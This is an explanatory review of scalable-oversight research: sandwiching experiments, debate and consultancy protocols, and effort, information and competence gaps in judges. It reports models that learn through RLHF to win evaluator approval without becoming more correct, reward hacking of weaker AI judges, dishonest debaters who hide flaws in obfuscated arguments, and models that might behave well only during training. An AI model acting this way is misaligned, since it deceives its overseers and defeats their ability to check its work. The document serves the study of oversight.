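# Effort gaps and competence gaps in experiments on overseeing superhuman AI

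## Why oversight of superhuman AI is practised on tasks people can check

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems accurately even when they outperform their supervisors. Researchers have defined it in two ways. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei and colleagues described it in 2016 as the problem of making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight when training a model. In this definition, human attention is scarce. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, which makes human ability the scarce resource. The difference matters for testing because an experiment can make attention scarce without making ability scarce.

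When Bowman and colleagues wrote, no AI system broadly exceeded human abilities. Three years later, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which presents datasets of annotated errors for oversight research, suggested that scalable oversight might already be needed in practice, since AI systems were matching or passing experts in a growing number of fields. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. The public evidence about these methods comes from experiments on questions that somebody can already answer.

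### How human judgements become a training signal

Training a model requires a signal that marks some behaviours as better than others. For a video game, a computer can calculate this signal from the score. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that no such calculation exists for many useful tasks. People have to supply the signal for these tasks, which they can do by demonstrating the right behaviour or by picking the better of two outputs.

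The usual training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. First, people evaluate a sample of the model's outputs. Next, developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those evaluations, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the original model over many rounds so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model. No step measures correctness directly. The process depends on people's judgments of whether outputs are good, and the reward model copies their mistakes too.

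How much this matters depends on the task. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, distinguish three levels of difficulty. Some tasks a person can demonstrate, such as using a robotic gripper to pick up a block. Others are too difficult for a person to perform but easy enough to judge, such as making an unfamiliar robot body do a backflip. Beyond these lie tasks where a person cannot tell whether even an explained answer is right, because the flaw is too subtle or the behaviour too hard to understand without help. RLHF can cope with a backflip. It has no good way of coping with an answer whose flaws the judge cannot see. (The judge, here and throughout, is the person or weaker model that must decide whether an AI's output is right or good.)

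Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people giving feedback cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training will reward a model for sounding truthful, whether or not it is. This is an example of what researchers call reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a computer program, and compared a model's outputs before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models were small by current standards and the evaluators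 had limited time, so the figures are better evidence that RLHF can raise approval without making answers much more correct than of how strong this effect is today.

Replacing the human judge with an AI does not remove the difficulty. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged a stronger model's answers to mathematics problems. Under ordinary training, the stronger model quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors. The problem grows as the gap between model and judge widens, and nothing in the present arrangement stops it from widening. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike says that as AI progresses, models can do harder tasks, but the tasks that unaided people can reliably evaluate do not get harder.

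### The experimenter's dilemma

To test a method for helping judges, researchers need reference answers that are hidden from the judges and can be used to score their verdicts. The superhuman AI work that this research is meant to help oversee has no reference answers. If someone could reliably tell which outputs were right, that person could do the supervising.

According to Leike, a good testbed (a task for trying out an oversight method) should come from the real world, be too hard for people to evaluate directly, and have a known answer. These requirements conflict, since a real task that people cannot evaluate seldom has a known answer. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes the same problem, which is that researchers want to know that they are doing a better job on problems where they do not know what a better job would look like.

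*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines the use of AI agents to do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Some questions in this research, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about the safety of the next, have no clear criteria for a right answer. Human judgement about them may be systematically wrong, so a reviewer's approval does not establish that the work is correct. Researchers also cannot safely release a powerful model and wait to see what it does. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that researchers can currently test their methods reliably only on models weaker than people.

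They still recommend testing on substitute tasks, such as one that a specialist finds easy to judge and an outsider finds hard, or a finished research project whose results came out after the model's training data ends. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike also suggests taking an existing answer and deliberately inserting a flaw. The experimenter then has good reason to think the altered version is worse, even without knowing how good the original was. However, it is difficult to make inserted flaws resemble the ones that models produce naturally.

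### Sandwiching

The best-known way of dealing with the dilemma is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, then a leading language model. Its training text contained a vast amount about symptoms and remedies, so it was plausibly capable of giving better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. By default, though, it continued the prompt as a random internet user might. The problem was how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get it to give the best advice it can, and how they would know when they had succeeded.

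Cotra wanted researchers to practise on tasks where a model could outperform some large group of people but no simple automatic signal would elicit that ability. Go would be a poor choice because each game ends in a win or a loss, which is all the signal the program AlphaGo Zero needed to learn to play better than any human.

Cotra's proposal was to place a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model and one more capable, and to look for ways of helping the first group reproduce the judgements of the second. People who cannot code might train a coding model, for example, or people who barely know French might train a translator. Bowman and colleagues later set out the roles in detail. For medical advice they would run as follows:

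- The non-experts are people without clinical training. They understand the task and want it done well, but they lack knowledge or skill that they would need to do it, or to check it, without help.
- The model holds most of the relevant knowledge and does not reliably apply it. Its training text includes more medical research than any one clinician could absorb, together with much that is outdated or debunked.
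- The experts are clinicians, who can tell good advice from bad. They take part only at the end, to score the result.

The non-experts are not allowed to consult a clinician or the medical literature. They might ask the model the same question in many different ways and accept only the answers that it gives consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. They stop when they are convinced that the model is giving appropriate advice. The experts then compare the model's behaviour with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. If the two don't match, the researchers revise the method and start again. The aim is a method that non-experts can use correctly at the first attempt, without an expert to catch their errors, because nobody would be available to act as the expert for a superhuman system.

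Bowman and colleagues' own first experiment was less demanding. It used existing answer keys instead of experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One set of questions came from exams that often require specialised knowledge, which the participants lacked. The other set was about short stories of about 5,000 words, and the five minutes allowed left participants short of time. Assisted participants beat the model working alone by about 10 percentage points on these tasks.

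*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design. Its non-experts are software users who cannot fully specify what they want or reliably verify what the model builds, and expert evaluation measures how closely the result matches what they intended.

Leike acknowledges in a later talk that sandwiching will stop being possible at some point, because there will be no more capable person left to hire. Cotra had anticipated this and was fairly hopeful that techniques would keep working beyond that point. If a technique worked in several fields, and for people at several levels of ability, Cotra saw no particular reason why it should stop working when a model moved from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. Applying any result from sandwiching to superhuman models depends on some extrapolation of this kind.

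Researchers began using long documents partly for convenience. Repeatable tests with real experts are difficult to set up, as Michael explains in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, so researchers often use a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words instead. Someone who has read the story plays the expert, and a judge who has not read it plays the non-expert. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) similarly presents book summaries as a test of oversight, because judging a summary directly would take many hours of reading.

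### Decomposition, debate and consultancy

Decomposition means splitting a task into parts small enough for a person to judge, then combining the results. Wu and colleagues give the example of a report on climate interventions, which might be broken into narrower and narrower questions, down to how effective it is to reduce food waste. They also applied the idea to whole books by having a model summarise short passages and then summarise the summaries.

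Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Each side gains by exposing the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison with debate, to show what the second debater contributes. A single AI argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. The experimenters assign the answer at random, so that it is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of ordinary human feedback, in which the judge has one adviser who cannot be trusted and no opponent corrects that adviser.

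### The argument against long-document tests

The case that success on long documents says little about superhuman AI combines a worry about the judge with a worry about the model. It runs as follows:

1. On a long-document task, a person could check the answer in principle. The judge fails for lack of time, or because the experimenter has withheld the text.
2. A superhuman system may rely on reasoning that no person can check, even with all the material and ample time.
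3. The models in these experiments are not trying to mislead anyone. If one of them argues for a wrong answer, the experimenter told it to. A superhuman system might deceive its judge in pursuit of aims of its own.
4. Success against one obstacle is good evidence of success against a different one only if there is some reason to expect the same method to overcome both.
5. So success on long-document tasks shows little about whether a method could supervise superhuman systems.

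Bowkis and colleagues give a version of premise 2. They suggest that solutions for aligning superhuman AI may involve concepts alien to human thought, or rules of thumb that a model has picked up from patterns across vast amounts of data. A reviewer who cannot follow an argument that relies on these cannot find any error in it.

Cotra's original sandwiching proposal already discussed the worry in premise 3. It considered the objection that a dangerous model might behave helpfully throughout training because it knows it is being trained, then cause harm once it is out of training. Cotra granted that the suggested projects were not specifically designed to uncover such a model.

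The argument does not apply to some experiments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) includes tasks on which the judge sees everything the debaters see but is weaker in skill or reasoning. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues also avoid relying on a hidden text. They ask people to judge debates about scientific developments outside their expertise.

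The argument's conclusion is also limited. Someone can accept it and still expect decomposition or debate to work on superhuman systems, if they have other evidence for this. A defender of long-document tests can accept premises 1 to 4 and still reject the conclusion by giving the reason that premise 4 requires, for instance by showing that enough time and help can make up for missing skill.

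## Three reasons a judge can fail: time, information and competence

The case against long-document tests depends on a difference between a judge who runs out of time and a judge who could not follow the reasoning however long it took. A curve makes the difference easier to state. Take a set of questions with reference answers, and a judge who brings a certain level of skill and has certain material to consult. Let a(t) be the share of the questions that the judge gets right after spending t hours on each one. With no time at all the judge can only guess, and from there the curve normally rises. (This notation is the reference's own and is not standard in the field.)

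Whether the judge is good enough depends on two further numbers: the accuracy that the job requires, r, and the most time per question that anyone can afford, T. The gaps are then as follows:

- In an effort gap, a(t) is below r in the time the judge actually gets, but it would reach r at some point before T. The judge needs more hours, or something that does the work of more hours.
- In an information gap, a(t) stays below r because the judge lacks material that the AI can see. Once somebody supplies the material, the curve jumps and reaches r in an affordable time.
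- In a competence gap, the judge has all the material and a(t) still levels off below r. More time adds little, because the judge lacks knowledge, skill or understanding.

Information gaps also occur outside the laboratory. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in sentencing, estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that people could understand its statistical method if the company disclosed it. The company keeps the method a trade secret, so an auditor who spent longer looking at the scores would still not see how the tool produces them.

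GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, comes closer to a pure competence gap. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts scored 65%, while skilled non-experts scored 34% after an average of more than 30 minutes with unrestricted web access. Guessing would give 25%.

A judge can have more than one gap at once. A layperson who has not seen the data from a drug trial has an information gap, and may also have a competence gap if they cannot interpret the data once they see it. To tell the gaps apart, an experimenter can give the judge more time, then the missing material, and see how far the judge still falls short.

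Researchers often describe the gap more coarsely. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the judge and each AI adviser a single capability number, κ, and assumes that accuracy is an increasing function of κ. The judge is the weaker party if its κ is lower than that of at least one adviser. This assumption is convenient for mathematical work, but it includes no variable for time or for what the judge may read. A strong judge with little time and a weak judge with plenty of time could therefore have the same κ.

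*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* distinguishes more finely between gaps in information and gaps in skill or reasoning. On its tasks with a hidden article, the same judge answers once without the article and once with it, so the experiment directly measures how much the article helps. The paper argues that experiments should not rely on hidden information alone, since superhuman AIs will probably also differ from people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. Carro and colleagues agree. They chose their AI debaters and judges by general benchmark results, which reflect many abilities, though they acknowledge that this is a limited measure of the gap.

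### Where the boundaries blur

The curve holds the judge's skill fixed, but people who spend long enough on a question learn from it. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The paper describes some of the medical questions as needing many years of study. In one, the test-taker must say which damaged vessel explains the blood results of a man who has just had his thyroid removed. A layperson's curve on questions like this would probably be almost flat over an afternoon, but it would climb a long way over ten years that included medical school.

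The simplest convention is to let t count only the hours spent on the question itself. General training then counts as a change in skill, which moves the judge to a higher curve. The convention doesn't settle every case, because a judge who looks up "easement" has spent a minute on a legal question and has also learned a little law.

Budgets also make the boundary less clear. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Shlegeris, 2024) argues that the central use of scalable oversight is for AIs that take many actions, each of which people would understand if they investigated it for long enough. The discussion below the post gives the example of an AI that submits a change to a company's software. A reviewer has to decide how good the change is and whether it introduces a security flaw, which may mean studying the surrounding code, the tests, and the record of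 everything the AI did while making the change. A company might be able to afford that for one change but not for a thousand, so its budget per action determines how subtle a problem its reviewers can catch.

The distinction between effort and competence stops mattering when an action is so subtle that investigating it would cost more than the whole AI project's budget, because people then won't understand the action even if they are capable of it. Shlegeris doubts that this will be the usual situation with the first models able to transform society, which may not be much smarter than people. Shlegeris finds it very plausible that a dangerous action by such a model would survive a routine check, but implausible that it would survive an investigation backed by the project's whole budget. If so, many of the failures that people would be inclined to blame on the AI's superior intelligence will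 really be effort gaps that are expensive to close.

The affordable time T can also change. The same discussion raises the possibility that larger models will learn from fewer examples, in which case it might be best for developers to buy far fewer human judgements and spend much more on each. Even an affordable careful review may arrive too late, for instance when an AI agent has to stop work until it gets the result.

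Whether a judge has a competence gap also depends on the accuracy the job requires. A judge whose accuracy levels off at 92% has no gap if the job requires 90%, but has a competence gap if it requires 95%. Answer keys also contain mistakes, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be correct answers.

All of this assumes that each question has a right answer to score against. Many questions people want to ask an AI, such as whether a line of research is promising, have no settled answer. Two skilled judges with unlimited time could disagree on such a question, and a(t) would be undefined for both. Experiments seldom face this problem because dataset builders remove these questions.

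### The QuALITY dataset

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY*, the collection of long passages that much of the later work on oversight uses. Most of the passages are science fiction stories, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. They hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to write questions with four possible answers that a person could answer after reading the whole passage but not after skimming it. Writers earned a bonus for questions that readers with time got right and readers in a hurry got wrong.

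Two groups of annotators then tested the questions. The first group had 40 seconds to skim a passage or search it for keywords, then five more seconds to choose an answer. The second group read the passage with no time limit. Half of the final 6,737 questions are classed as hard, meaning that most of the first group got them wrong. Pang and colleagues discarded another 883 questions, about 12% of those written, because the second group did not agree on an answer or found the question ambiguous or unanswerable.

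To estimate how well people can do on QuALITY, new readers answered 367 of its questions without a time limit. The majority vote of three readers matched the answer key on 93.5% of the questions, and on 89.1% of the hard ones. A typical reader working alone may score lower than this, although researchers often quote 93.5% as human performance on QuALITY.

Bowman and colleagues later introduced the five-minute limit, and estimated that a story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The limit's severity depends on how many questions a judge answers about each story. The unhurried annotators took 50 to 60 minutes to read a passage and answer all 20 of its questions, or 2.5 to 3 minutes per question. A judge with one question about an unfamiliar story can't spread the reading time over several questions. The effort gap therefore results partly from how the experimenter assigns questions.

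Having five minutes to read a story also improves a reader's answers surprisingly little. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment got 48.6% of the questions right without help. In Pang and colleagues' tests, a language model that saw the questions and answer options but not the passage got 43.3%. That model had trained on other questions from the dataset, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that hurried readers got many of their correct answers by educated guessing.

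### One assistant, two kinds of task

Bowman and colleagues gave people the same kind of help on QuALITY and MMLU, so the two tasks can be used to compare a shortage of time with a shortage of knowledge. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter chat model trained to be helpful. On QuALITY, it was given the story, and participants could scroll through the text themselves until their five minutes ran out. MMLU had no time limit. Participants working without the assistant could not search the web or use any other outside resource.

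The last line for each kind of score in the table below shows the share of the gap that the assistant closed. This is how much participants' score improved when they worked with the assistant instead of alone, divided by the difference between the reference score and their score alone. For the average participant on QuALITY, that is (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6), or about 63%.

| | QuALITY | MMLU |
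|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 93.5% (untimed readers) | 90% (estimate for experts) |
| Assistant alone, best method | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| Average participant alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Average participant with assistant | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Share of gap closed | 63% | 55% |
| Group vote alone | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| Group vote with assistant | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| Share of gap closed | 83% | 50% |

The assistant helped the average participant nearly as much on exam questions as on long stories. The difference is larger in the group vote, which gives more weight to confident participants. The vote is also the fairer comparison for QuALITY, because the reference score for QuALITY is a vote too.

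Pooling the answers helped more on MMLU without the assistant and more on QuALITY with it. Without the assistant, pooling added only 1.4 points on QuALITY, perhaps because nobody had time to find the relevant part of the story. It added 8.8 points on MMLU, as one would expect if different people know different things. With the assistant, pooling added 9.2 points on QuALITY and 2.6 on MMLU. One possible explanation for the smaller gain on MMLU is that several participants accepted the same false statements from the assistant, and a vote cannot correct an error that most voters share.

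Participants' notes show why the assistant's help may have been more dependable on QuALITY. They asked the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the story to make sure the quotation was real. Even when the assistant only paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive word they could search for.

This works only if a short extract is usually enough to answer a question, and there is some evidence that it is. *L-Eval* (2023), which reused 202 QuALITY questions and corrected or deleted those with errors, found that most QuALITY questions can be answered by extracting the right paragraphs. Pang and colleagues were more doubtful. When they used the correct answer to select the most relevant sentences, their best model still scored only 78.3%. However, models in 2021 were poor at reading comprehension, so missing text may not explain the shortfall. Pang and colleagues'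 annotators judged that only about a quarter of the hard questions needed a third of the passage or more. The assistant was least helpful on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, where it tended to invent details or read too much into weak hints.

On MMLU, participants had no source to check against. They asked the assistant for definitions before mentioning the question, presented each possible answer as a separate true-or-false statement, and reset the conversation in between so that earlier replies would not influence later ones. They learned to trust its facts more than its long chains of reasoning. These are sensible ways to detect inconsistency, but they miss a mistake that the assistant makes every time.

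In one conversation, the question was which leadership style had produced the most work in a well-known 1939 psychology experiment. The assistant wrongly rejected authoritarian leadership and favored democratic leadership, and the participant chose the democratic answer. The assistant also contradicted itself by ranking a "participative" style above the democratic one in one of its replies.

The confidence ratings support the same conclusion. With the assistant, participants' average confidence on QuALITY rose from 38% to 75% and their accuracy from 48.6% to 76.8%. On MMLU, confidence rose from 54% to 80% and accuracy from 57.2% to 75.4%. Bowman and colleagues' measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 17 to 7 points on QuALITY but rose from 6 to 12 on MMLU, so participants became better at judging their own accuracy on QuALITY and worse on MMLU. This ability matters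 as much for oversight as accuracy does, because a judge who knows which verdicts are likely to be wrong can ask for a second opinion on them.

### How much of the MMLU gap is missing competence

Part of the shortfall in the MMLU column was probably due to an information gap rather than a competence gap, because participants were not allowed to search the web. In one question, a deed forbids the buyers of some farmland to divide it into lots smaller than two acres, and the task is to choose the legal name for such a restriction. The participant asked the assistant to define each possible answer, which a law dictionary could have done just as well. But the participant also asked which answer fit the restriction, and the assistant correctly replied that it was a negative covenant. The conversation doesn't show whether the participant could have applied the definitions to the case without help.

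*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* lists MMLU among the tasks with no information gap, because the AI has no article that the judge lacks. That is true of the material each side receives during the test, but in training the AI also learned from textbooks and websites that a person without web access cannot open.

Other MMLU questions would take longer to answer with a search engine. For the thyroid question, a person would first have to work out what the blood results meant. Bowman and colleagues did not test anyone with web access but no assistant, so their figures cannot show how the 55% divides between facts participants could have looked up and understanding they lacked.

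### How far to trust the figures

Each task in the experiment had five participants, and the published scores exclude one from each. The excluded person on QuALITY scored 89% in five minutes without help, against 49% for the other four, and the one on MMLU scored 84% against 57%. Bowman and colleagues could not completely rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the two they concluded that one was unusually good at speed-reading and the other at trivia. They excluded both because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can provide. Including them would have raised the unassisted averages to about 57% on QuALITY and 63% on MMLU, leaving a smaller gap to close.

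The speed-reader, who could get through a story in five minutes, scored close to the untimed readers. This is what one would expect if the other timed readers mainly lacked time.

Each score also rests on only 100 questions, and participants answered different questions with and without the assistant. By the usual formula for sampling error, the choice of questions alone could shift the difference between two group votes by about 12 points in either direction. The 36-point improvement on QuALITY is far too large to be explained by this error, but the 12-point improvement on MMLU is about the same size as the margin of error.

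No one measured the 90% for experts on MMLU either. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated it at 89.8% from the scores of top exam candidates, and made educated guesses where they had no scores. The assistant would have closed 65% of the average participant's gap if the true figure were 85%, but only 48% if it were 95%. The judges' starting score also depends heavily on who they are. Hendrycks and colleagues report that ordinary online workers scored 34.5% on MMLU, more than 20 points below Bowman and colleagues' participants.

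Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which would never happen with a real superhuman system, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. There is little sign that this inflated the scores, because accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. Participants also did the assisted questions first, so any benefit from practice would have raised their unassisted scores. Still, because they had this feedback, they did not have to do the hardest part of the job, which is deciding without an answer key that a method has become reliable enough to use.

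A better assistant would probably raise the assisted scores even if oversight did not improve. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that, across dozens of language models, scores on QuALITY had an 89% correlation with a measure of general capability. Comparing assisted participants with the assistant alone is therefore more informative than comparing them with unassisted people. Participants with the assistant outscored it on both tasks, so they must have contributed something themselves, even on exam questions that they could not answer well without help.

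Each of the three gaps can occur whether the model is trying to help the judge or deceive them, because none of the definitions depends on the model's intent. The assistant in this experiment made many false statements, but nobody had trained or instructed it to convince the participants of wrong answers. When they corrected it, it usually accepted the correction, sometimes even when they had misunderstood.

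## Whether enough time and help can close a competence gap

A defender of long-document tests needs a reason to expect that a method which makes up for missing time will also make up for missing competence. The most ambitious reason on offer is that a competence gap is just a very large effort gap. A layperson's accuracy on a hard proof may level off for as many hours as anyone can afford, but perhaps it would climb again if the layperson spent fifty years working through every definition and every inference. The question would then be whether help can bring the fifty years down to an afternoon. The argument has three premises:

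1. A hard judgement can be split into short, simple steps.
2. A person can check each step correctly without understanding the whole.
3. Helpers can point to the step on which the answer depends, so the person has to check only a few.

If all three premises hold, a person with the right help can judge correctly in a practical amount of time. Premises 1 and 2 turn the competence gap into an effort gap, and premise 3 means that the effort gap is small enough to close in practice.

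### People consulting copies of themselves

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, described an idealised version of this. A person can ask a machine questions, and the machine answers exactly as that person would if they had the machine too. A huge tree of copies of the same person then answers a hard question, with each copy doing a small part of the work.

Amplification is a plan for approximating this tree with a real model. A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly, then repeat the process with the improved model. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that debate is closely related to this plan. The main difference is that a debate follows only one path down the tree.

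The research organisation Ought called decomposition "factored cognition" when a person splits the task. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likens it to debate: the person ends up with subtasks they can solve in a manageable time, much as a debate ends with an easily verified claim. Both approaches therefore depend on premises 1 and 2. Neither premise is safe to assume for every task, and splitting up novels has caused problems in practice.

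### Two debaters and a million steps

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, lets us state the argument exactly. Suppose that one AI debater, Alice, claims that a computation of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps ends in a certain state, and another, Bob, says she is wrong. Everyone agrees on the starting state and the rule that leads from each state to the next. A judge who needed one minute per step would take about two years, working without a break, to check the whole computation.

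Irving and colleagues describe a much faster way to settle the dispute:

1. Alice states what the computation had reached at the halfway point, after 524,288 steps.
2. Bob says which half contains an error.
3. Alice states the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and so on. The disputed stretch shrinks to 262,144 steps, then 131,072, and after 20 rounds it is a single step.
4. The judge applies the rule once and sees whether Alice's claim about that step is right.

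To see why this catches a lie, suppose Alice's final state is wrong. The disputed stretch then starts from a correct state and ends in a wrong one. If Alice's midpoint is correct, the second half starts correct and ends wrong, and if the midpoint is wrong, the first half does. Bob can therefore keep choosing such a half until a single step remains, which also starts correct and ends wrong. If Alice is honest, every midpoint is correct, so Bob has no false step to lead the judge to.

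Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round. A computation of 2³⁰⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, would need 300 rounds.

Irving and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Let H be a fast procedure that stands in for the judge. A judge working alone can settle the questions that H answers directly, a class known as P. A judge who checks one AI's answer x to a question q can settle those where some x makes H(q, x) come out true, a class known as NP. Each further reply adds another layer:

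∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

In words, Alice can choose an opening statement and then respond to whatever Bob says at each turn so that H eventually accepts. If the number of statements may grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

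The proof puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. In the worked example, Bob has to know whether each midpoint is correct, which generally requires running the computation. Running it is easy for a million steps and impossible for 2³⁰⁰, even though the judge would still have little work to do.

### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debate protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, one debater writes out the entire chain of reasoning, the other names one step as a mistake, and people judge only that step. The number of human judgements therefore stays the same however long the reasoning is.

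They also allow for people who disagree. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. If Alice leaves out a study as flawed, Alice must also predict what share of human raters would agree, say three quarters. If Bob objects, raters vote on the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to the prediction.

The number of judgements needed can be very large even if it doesn't grow. If the conclusion's probability shifts by no more than the largest shift in any individual judgement's probability, the protocol as written would need about 20 million judgements to settle one objection. The constants were presumably chosen to make the proof simple, and a practical version would need far fewer judgements.

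The more important limit is that the theorems cover only reasoning that a person could have verified by reading the whole transcript with enough care. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to go further. The theorems therefore assume premises 1 and 2 and prove only premise 3. They show that a very large effort gap can be closed with little work, but they give no reason to think that any particular competence gap is an effort gap.

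*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses debate query complexity, the minimum number of bits of a debate that the judge has to read. It treats a computation as a circuit of simple logical operations, or gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's answer, then the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit of s gates this comes to log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of 2²⁰ gates. The judge cannot do much better in general, because a question that depends on all n bits of its input requires at least log₂ n queries.

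The paper's headline figure is around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. The general formula guarantees a number that low only when the circuit is about as large as the input. For a circuit as large as the cube of the input's size, it guarantees at most about 63. Both numbers are small enough that the judge's reading time does not limit debate. But the debaters again have unlimited computing power, and Bob always knows which gate to name.

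### Flaws that neither debater can find

When people played the debaters, Bob often did not know where to point. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran debates between people about physics questions and fixed weaknesses in the rules one after another. For example, dishonest debaters were evasive, so the rules began to require explicit lists of claims. Dishonest debaters also used ambiguous wording and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the rules let opponents question a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the argument.

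None of the repairs stopped a dishonest debater from building a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. In the computation of 2²⁰ steps, the error would be a single false step whose position Bob doesn't know. He would have to guess in every round, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

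Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be a product of smaller primes that nobody has found. The honest debater says that the number has factors, because a reliable test shows that it is not prime. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has no factors at all. One of these two claims must be false, but a debater who could always tell which one could factor RSA-2048. If the debate continues into smaller and smaller ranges, almost every claim that the judge checks will be true.

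Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would cause trouble in practice, since an honest debater could explain to the judge why finding factors is much harder than testing for them. They were more worried about the physics arguments, and they describe how to build such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has either reached a claim that is true and easy to defend, or collected so many false assumptions that almost anything follows.

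Honest arguments can look much the same. One, about a problem involving icebergs, had more than 20 parts before it reached even one claim simple enough to judge. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out, the two debaters often disagreed only slightly about how likely the final claims were, at most by about 100% versus 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

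They conclude that judges can trust an argument only if checking random parts of it would probably expose a flaw. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough that it can be wrong only if many of its parts are wrong. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by such arguments.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by giving Bob an easier job. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. A round goes as follows:

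1. Alice splits the claim under discussion into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice gains if this turns out to be correct, and gains more the further off Bob was. In the last round a human judgement decides the matter. In earlier rounds, the estimates that Bob gives for the next set of subclaims decide it.

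Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that each has a 90% chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice does the same in the next round, the error is about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that she cannot find either.

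An honest Alice can still beat a Bob who lies. Bob eventually has to contradict an earlier estimate or face the human judge. Because the rewards grow each round, the reward Alice earns at that point outweighs any earlier losses.

This guarantee for an honest Alice assumes that she can answer every subclaim that comes up and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε, for some fairly small number ρ. For example, if two thirds of studies find a drug effective, overturning the claim that most do would require errors in a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ = 4. An argument that needs all q of its subclaims to be true has ρ = q, because a single error makes it fail.

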